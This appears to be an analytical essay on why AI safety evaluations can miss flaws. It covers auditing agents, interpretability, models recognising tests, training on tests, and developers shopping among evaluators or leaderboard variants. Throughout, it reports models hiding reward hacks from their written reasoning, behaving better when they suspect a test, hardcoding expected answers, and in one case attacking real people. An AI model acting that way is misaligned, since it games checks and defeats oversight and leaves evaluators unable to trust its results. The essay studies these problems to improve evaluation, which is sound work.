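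Behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion were easy to find because the models showed them in ordinary conversation. The bias towards Anthropic's researchers was much harder to find. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and none of the tools that examine internals helped. When the agent had the target model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

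How the researchers had trained the target mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator of a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles. The evaluator also wouldn't know that there was exactly one flaw to find, or get ten guesses, so the test was easier than a real evaluation in some ways. But stronger models could probably do much better than Haiku 4.5. The success rates are therefore a better guide to which tools help than to how much today's auditors would miss.

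False alarms are a problem for automated auditors too. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models read the logs of other AI agents. The models caught up to 98% of cases of cheating on tasks and 71% to 81% of cases of sandbagging, all of them synthetic, but they also raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

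In practice the ratio could be much worse, because most logs contain no misconduct. Suppose one log in 1,000 contains some, and an auditor catches 98% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In a million logs, the auditor would flag 980 with misconduct and 49,950 without it. A person who checked every flagged log would find real misconduct in about one in 52.

Automated auditing can also be expensive. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage. The investigators already knew that something had gone wrong. Evaluators searching for a flaw that may not exist don't have that starting point, which supports the claim that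 an evaluator on a fixed fee will be tempted to search too little.

### Whether complexity is to blame

A hard mathematical problem hides the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, even though the networks are tiny and simple by current standards and an evaluator can read every number in them. Complexity therefore can't be the whole reason that flaws stay hidden, although people often argue that nobody can know what is hidden in a model that nobody understands.

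The claim is more plausible for larger models, but researchers have recently found that the parts of these models are easier to understand than most had thought. A neuron is a small unit in a network that computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. For years, the standard view was that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers supposed that networks represented more concepts than they had neurons, and they trained additional models, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

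Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that view and now thinks it was wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the apparent mixtures mostly come from faults in old models and from related meanings that develop from one another. For instance, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". The neuron for cats and cars seems to have responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

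Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, has two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one distinguishes one job from two.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that describing a model's computations takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron pushes the model towards the name "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program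 John the Ripper. Its inputs make it seem to have two unrelated functions, but its output is the same in both cases. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may both be about right. Someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a decision, and so can still miss a flaw.

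The combinations get harder to follow as models grow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) checked this on 23 open models by counting how many neurons each needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

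### Whether readable parts make flaws findable

Researchers have already used readable neurons to expose at least one kind of hidden flaw. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, and the model then fails to answer the dangerous questions in an ordinary test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the unlearning methods they tried on open models appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that neurons helped to show how. An honest developer could easily have missed this flaw. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted by finetuning (further training on a narrow set of examples).

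Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, though. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that finetuning on a narrow subject leaves marks that simple tools can read. An evaluator can compare the finetuned model with the original to see what changed. If a flaw developed gradually during the main training, there may be no clean original to compare it with. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's "introspection adapter", an add-on trained to make finetuned models report their own hidden behaviours. It worked on models outside its training set, but those models also had planted behaviours.

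Another approach is to translate a model's activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations and another to reconstruct them from the description. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Agents with the tool were also better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, though they still failed most of the time. The website Noqta gives their success rate as 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

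A readable description may also be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers started such a translator off with implausible statements about what the model was thinking. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. But it reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as a normal translator, so an evaluator who judged it by that accuracy would have trusted it.

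Auditors sometimes find the right evidence inside a model but don't work out what is wrong with it. Some of the models made by Sheshadri and colleagues cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the auditing agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating.

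Rare flaws are especially hard to find because researchers usually work out what a neuron does from examples of text that activate it. If a flaw appears only on a very unusual input, those examples probably won't include that input, and the neuron's description will leave out the flaw. Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's original purpose was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which is a stricter test than explaining neurons on ordinary text. The neurons that nobody understands also matter more than their small share suggests, because 2% to 4% of the two million poles in a million-neuron model is 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

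Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how models function, but its aims are now more modest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Such research is increasingly needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, evaluators who see only what a model writes will miss more, even when they test carefully.

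## Models that recognise a test and tests that are trained on

A test can miss even a common flaw that nobody planted. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it does later with customers. If the developer has trained the model on the test, it may do well only on those questions.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean because US limits on nitrogen oxides, which form smog and damage the lungs, were stricter than Europe's. It hoped to show European regulators how clean diesel engines could be. The budget was reportedly about $50,000.

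The engineers loaded portable measuring equipment into three cars and drove them around California, and one of them also between Los Angeles and Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly kept within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator, where cars drive on rollers.

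In a September 2015 notice to Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how the company's engine software detected an emissions test. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, nobody needs to steer and the speed follows a fixed schedule. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls properly. Otherwise, it switched to a setting that made them much less effective.

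The official tests missed this because they all took place in a laboratory, on a schedule that any carmaker could look up. Carmakers ran most of the tests themselves and the EPA repeated only a sample, but an independent laboratory following the same schedule would have got the same clean result. Changing the test was therefore more important than changing who ran it. Regulators already had portable equipment for testing vehicles outside the laboratory, but they used it mostly on heavy trucks.

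The engineers published their measurements in 2014 without knowing what had caused the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled some cars. It admitted the truth only after California retested the recalled cars and regulators refused to approve the next year's models. The engineers had found the discrepancy on a small budget, but getting an explanation took an authority that could keep the cars off the market. The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests without describing them in advance. The European Union introduced on-road tests in 2017.

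### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is probably being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning about the test, as Volkswagen's software did. A language model can use many more clues than a car can, such as an implausible company name or an oddly convenient chance to do something wrong. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some models search their test environment for the program that will grade them.

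Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, so their figures are hard to compare. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an evaluator who relied on what the models wrote would have wrongly concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

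AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends). AISI published the figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility is easier than correctly identifying a test, so this doesn't mean that recognition rose from 80% to 96%. Other companies' models have shown similar behaviour. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

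Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if readings of the model's internals connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a choice it made. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored 43% by this measure, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This omission is serious because a model that suspects a test but behaves the same causes no problem for the evaluator.

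Some evidence suggests that models do behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a different task whose scoring had a real weakness, so its very low cheating rate on most of peralice's benchmark probably made it look more honest than it was. The experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls them tentative. Hobbhahn reports a similar pattern: models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers induced it.

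Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test, by tampering with software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust in that case, because the test may be the reason for it.

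XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the test. If two organisations with this much expertise can't agree on what an improvement means, a reader of the published scores is unlikely to be able to tell.

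### How much recognition weakens a clean result

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would deliberately write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant then passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000.

This calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and writes insecure code in 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Passing 1,000 tests is then much weaker evidence:

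| Share of tests that a misaligned assistant recognises | Chance that the assistant is misaligned after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 96% | 40% |
| All | 50% |

If the assistant recognises 96% of the tests, the company would need about 25,000 tests to learn as much as it would from 1,000 that the assistant never recognised. If the assistant recognises every test, running more of them will not help.

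AISI's 96% doesn't belong in this table, because Mythos 5.2 may have considered whether it was being tested and decided it wasn't, and nothing suggests that it would write insecure code whenever it concluded it was unobserved. The figure also covers only tests. If a model suspected a test just as often in real conversations, it would behave much the same in both, and its test results would be a fair guide to its real behaviour. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real conversations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's methods for measuring how well models can make this distinction and how inclined they are to try.

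Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests in which Gemini worked on code from the company's real alignment research projects. The testers added no artificial weaknesses, because the tasks themselves gave the model opportunities to sabotage safeguards such as the monitor that reads its reasoning. Real codebases also made Anthropic's automated audits look much more like ordinary use. But outsiders don't have this material unless the developer shares it, so in this respect the developer is better placed to test its own model. An outside evaluator who gets only the model will tend to build tests that are easier for the model to recognise.

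### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone wanting it to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers intended to cheat. Kovařík and colleagues give two older examples. In one, a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping an object. In the other, researchers checked how fast digital organisms reproduced in particular episodes, to stop them from evolving to reproduce quickly. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

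Something similar could happen to a language model if its developer trains it on artificial scenarios and rewards good behaviour in them. The training would give the same reward to a model that behaves well everywhere and to one that behaves well only in artificial scenarios. No one would have written code to detect tests, so investigators would have no engineer to question, and the developer could be as badly deceived as everyone else.

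The developer's motive therefore matters less here than it did at Volkswagen. A company that plans to use a model for its own research has good reasons to find out how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. But the company can still benefit from not looking too closely, because it can then publish an excellent score, believe it, and mention evaluation awareness only in a paragraph about limitations.

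A developer could also cheat much as Volkswagen did, by giving evaluators a different version of the model from the one it sells. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that developers may have an incentive to do this, because changes that make a model more useful to customers can make it do worse in an audit. They suggest giving every version an identifying code that reveals nothing else about it, so that an evaluator could check that the released model is the one it tested. This check would catch a substitution, but it wouldn't catch a single model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

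### Why a score loses value once a model trains on it

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A test score depends partly on the property the evaluator cares about and partly on peculiarities of the test. Training raises the score in whatever way is easiest, and learning the peculiarities is often easier than acquiring the property.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of an evaluator's 500 prompts, a failure rate of 10%. The developer then trains the model on those prompts until it fails on only five, or 1%. This result doesn't show whether the model has learned a general lesson or only how to handle those 500 prompts. On new prompts of the same kind, it will fail about 1% of the time if it has learned the general lesson, but still about 10% if it has learned only the original prompts.

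Google ran into a version of this problem by accident in a small training run that did not contribute to any product. A penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a model a high score without properly doing the task, also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who judged the model by how openly it discussed shortcuts would have thought it was improving.

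Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common over the run, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but Kovařík and colleagues describe an earlier case at OpenAI, where a model penalised for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs and kept the behaviour.

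Google's training run made the model's written reasoning less informative for any test that relies on reading it, including tests not yet written. An outside evaluator can't prevent this by keeping its questions secret, so it needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised during training. If the developer rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, the evaluator should look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves.

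### Contamination and secret questions

Contamination, the accidental use of test questions in training, is hard to avoid because people post, translate and discuss popular tests online. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured the effect by writing new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a well-known public set. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, although the leading models showed little difference. In a safety test, a model that has read about the scenario may also recognise it and adjust its behaviour, even if it never saw the right answer.

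An evaluator who sees only a model's answers often can't tell whether contamination explains them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included many TikZ animals, and there are collections of them online. To find out, the evaluator would have to search the training data, which the developer usually wants to keep private for commercial reasons and sometimes because of copyright claims. The developer could search for the evaluator's questions itself, but only if the evaluator handed them over.

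The simplest protection is a held-out test, whose questions nobody publishes or gives to the people who train the model. If a developer arranges this internally, outsiders have to trust that the arrangement works, and its trainers and evaluators both answer to managers who want the model to do well. An outside evaluator can write questions that nobody at the developer has seen. This is the main benefit of separating the organisations as well as the information, and it would be valuable even if every developer were honest. An outside evaluator can also test several companies' models on the same unseen questions.

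An evaluator who keeps test questions secret may still reveal them to the developer by running the test. Most outsiders use a frontier model through the developer's servers, which receive every prompt and can store it. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and not on the version that the puzzles' makers keep fully secret. Some questions, such as those covering sensitive details of cyberattacks, are also too dangerous to share.

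Running the model on the evaluator's own computers would protect the questions, but the developer would have to hand over weights that are expensive to produce and could be stolen. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy, because each side needs something that the other wants to protect. They discuss cryptography and secure hardware as possible solutions, and find that existing arrangements do especially little to protect evaluators. For now, the most practical option is probably a contract that forbids the developer to store or use the prompts, though the evaluator can't easily check that the developer complies.

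Keeping test questions secret does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it. An evaluator needs questions that are both unseen and realistic, but the most realistic ones are often based on material that the developer supplied.

### Telling the developer about a flaw without giving away the test

An evaluator can tell the developer about every flaw while keeping secret some of the prompts that reveal it. This answers most of the objection that secret tests prevent developers from learning what to fix. In the earlier example, the evaluator could write 600 prompts, give the developer 500 and keep 100. After the repair, it would expect about one failure among the 100 if the model had learned the general lesson, and about ten if it had learned only the disclosed prompts. One hundred secret prompts are therefore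 enough for a common flaw, because an evaluator that accepted repairs with three or fewer failures would wrongly accept a useless repair less than 1% of the time and wrongly reject a good one about 2% of the time.

The 100 prompts lose some of their value each time the evaluator reuses them. A developer that submitted 50 useless repairs, each with an independent chance of passing by luck, would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one accepted. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts or write new prompts for each one. New prompts cost money, which is a good reason to fund evaluators continuously rather than just pay for one test before release. The secret prompts should also have different writers from the disclosed ones, because a model may learn the style of the disclosed prompts.

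Withholding test questions is also unfair to developers in one respect, because they can't check failures they aren't allowed to see. The evaluator may have misunderstood an answer or marked a sensible refusal as a fault. A third party could review a sample of the disputed answers without showing them to the training team.

Repairs to rare flaws are harder to check. An evaluator who has found only three examples of a failure after months of work may be unable to produce many more, and can hardly hold any back, because the developer will need all three to understand what went wrong. After that, nobody will have a good way to check the repair.

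The method also works badly if the model has learned to recognise the scenario. Training on the disclosed prompts may teach the model that situations of this kind are tests, and it will then pass the secret prompts too, while still misbehaving with customers. To detect this, the evaluator would have to compare the test results with the model's behaviour in real use, as the engineers in West Virginia did with cars. The engineers could rent a Volkswagen and drive it, but the records of how people use a frontier model belong mostly to its developer.

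## How choice among evaluators biases the result

Even when a test is realistic and the model doesn't recognise it as a test, honest evaluators will sometimes disagree about the result. A developer that consults several evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report will look better than it should, even though nobody has lied. Economists call this ratings shopping, after the credit ratings that companies buy in order to borrow.

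### How far the best result overstates the truth

Suppose several evaluators score a model's safety, and each score is the true value plus an independent error. The errors are normally distributed with an average of zero, so no evaluator systematically favours the developer. Their standard deviation is *s*, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within *s* of the true value.

The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in the long run, so the higher score overstates the true value by half the average gap. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation *s*, their difference has a standard deviation of *s*√2 and the gap averages 2*s*/√π. The expected overstatement is therefore *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*.

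The overstatement grows with the number of scores, though more and more slowly. The last column of the table is for a model whose true value is one standard deviation below the pass mark.

| Scores obtained | Average overstatement by the best one | Chance that the model passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 82% |

Averaging all ten scores would give an estimate with a standard deviation of only 0.32*s*, so the scores are very informative together unless the developer chooses which ones to publish.

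Evaluators who use similar methods make similar errors, so the developer gains less by choosing among them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the overstatement is half as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors. But the error they share remains even if the developer publishes every result.

Readers who know that a developer bought ten assessments can subtract 1.54*s* from the best score. If the developer doesn't reveal how many it bought, readers can't make this correction, and a developer that bought only one has no easy way to prove it.

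### Why complexity encourages shopping

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses an economic model of this behaviour to explain the inflated credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. In the model, a seller is auctioning a financial asset and can consult two rating agencies. The seller privately sees a "shadow rating" from one agency, decides whether to get another, and then pays to publish one, both or neither. Both agencies are honest, and their ratings are correct on average.

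Investors dislike risk, so a second published rating can raise an asset's price just by making them more certain of its value. But if the second rating is much lower than the first, it also lowers their estimate of that value. Sellers hide the second rating when they would lose more from the lower estimate and the publication fee than they would gain from the added certainty.

Skreta and Veldkamp define a more complex asset as one with noisier ratings. Rating agencies nearly agree about a simple asset, so a seller gains little by choosing between them. Above a certain level of complexity, the ratings differ enough that the seller profits from shopping for the highest one. The bias then grows with complexity, until the ratings are so noisy that investors mostly ignore them and sellers stop buying them. Before that point, a seller may prefer to design a more complex asset to get a wider range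 of ratings to choose from.

Frontier AI models are complex enough that experts can disagree about them. Three chemists disagreed about how much Mythos 5.1 could help them, and the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. A developer could find an honest expert on either side of such a dispute.

The theory depends on investors taking published ratings at face value. If they treated every missing rating as bad news, sellers would have to publish every rating. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors had no reason to be so suspicious before 2008, because they had mostly dealt with simpler assets whose ratings had been reliable. Buyers of AI systems may be warier now, but they can't work out from suspicion alone how many reports a developer has withheld.

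Competition between agencies makes the bias worse. A new agency gives the seller another rating to choose from, and if competition also lowers the price of shadow ratings, sellers will buy more of them.

Charging investors instead would stop the shopping, because an investor who is deciding how much to bid wants all the information available. However, it might leave nobody willing to buy a rating. Say a rating costs $1 million to produce and is worth $20,000 to each of 200 investors. If they all buy it, each pays $5,000 and is better off. But if nobody else buys, a single investor would have to pay $1 million for something worth $20,000. Investors can also learn something for free by watching what better-informed people are willing to pay. Skreta and Veldkamp think that large institutions might still buy ratings for themselves. This is less likely to work for AI safety, since many of the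 people a flaw could harm are not customers.

### What happened to credit ratings

The years before 2008 fit the theory fairly well. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) are bundles of loans or securities, divided into slices with different levels of risk. Sales of CDOs built from other structured products grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Complex CDOs defaulted significantly more often than simple corporate bonds with the same ratings.

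But there are other explanations. Skreta and Veldkamp note in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that the agencies may have made the same honest mistake of underestimating how many mortgages would default together. Publishing every rating would not have corrected an error they all shared. The agencies may also have inflated ratings to please their clients. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that the two largest, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, later settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage securities. The crisis is therefore poor evidence for a theory about honest agencies, although shopping probably made it worse.

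A change in the 1970s gives a cleaner test of whether ratings depend on who pays. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

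S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. The higher ratings reduced the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

The bond comparison is better evidence that payment changes an evaluator's judgement than that companies hide bad results. Every bond in it had a rating from both agencies, so hiding bad ratings can't have mattered much unless issuers bought the S&P rating only when they expected a good one.

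S&P's higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. S&P may have been too strict before 1974. Better information doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only where the fees or the risks were high, though information does help most with riskier bonds. The evidence that ratings rose is strong, but it doesn't show whether investors were worse off.

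### Competition among vehicle inspectors

If some evaluators are known to be stricter than others, a customer can also shop for a lenient one without seeing any results in advance. Lenient evaluators will then get more business, even if every evaluator is sincere.

Many US states license private garages to test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition normally forces businesses to give customers what they want, which in this case was a passing result.

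Some of these garages were cheating, so their leniency goes beyond the bias that honest evaluators produce. But the rules also allowed a single garage to choose among test results. Pierce and Snyder explain that an inspector may stop or repeat a test that doesn't seem to represent the car's true emissions. That is sensible when a test has gone wrong, but it also lets an inspector keep testing a borderline car until it passes. A car with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three. An AI evaluator creates the same bias by adjusting the setup and rerunning a test only when the result is disappointing.

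### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have also shopped for favorable scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses.

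*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that Arena let developers test unreleased variants privately and withhold the scores. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

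Singh and colleagues also tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are less convincing, partly because the paper gives inconsistent results. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

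Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because shopping exploits that error. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. Two identical copies would then differ by 11 points on average, and the highest score among 27 would overstate the true score by about 20. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. That is far below 100 points, but it could still move a model up a few places where the scores are close.

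Arena made a better objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation. The simulation doesn't distinguish between a variant that scores higher by luck and one that is really better. The effect of luck shrinks as new people vote, but a real difference remains. If a model gets 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 afterwards, and the leaderboard pools them, half of the overstatement due to luck remains. Arena thinks a good test should also help developers find their best model.

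This is reasonable if the variant is better in general. But it may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters, and the developer may release something else. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters. Arena later added the public version to the leaderboard and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the Llama 4 results "a little bit" by using different models for different tests, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

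Selection can also mislead the developer. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that if a team chooses the best version of a system on some test data and reports its score on the same data, a near tie or a slight decline can look like an improvement. The team might then deploy the wrong version. It can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the site, then called LMArena, began to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, Arena marks the score of every model first tested anonymously as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Developers that offer the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that they will release the same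 model. These rules deal quite well with lucky scores and with developers releasing a different model from the one tested. But developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't like.

Arena also has a larger financial stake than it used to. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of model performance to AI companies and other businesses. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Some of the companies that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, just as bond issuers are customers of the agencies that rate them. There is no evidence that this has affected the rankings.

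### What shopping would do to a safety report

Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is. Nobody has shown that a developer chose among safety evaluators to get a better result. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely explain the choice of evaluator, so outsiders would probably not notice if a developer did this.

The effect could be large. Take a model with a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and three honest evaluators, each of whom would catch the flaw 70% of the time and wrongly report one in 5% of sound models. If their errors are independent, the same three evaluations can be either reassuring or close to useless:

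| What the developer publishes | Chance that it could publish this about a flawed model | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A clean report from the only evaluator it hired | 30% | 7% |
| One clean report, chosen from three | 66% | 14% |
| Three clean reports, with none withheld | 3% | Under 1% |

### Publishing every assessment

The obvious remedy is to make developers publish all their assessments. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Willison adds that the hidden scores would help people judge how well a company develops its models.

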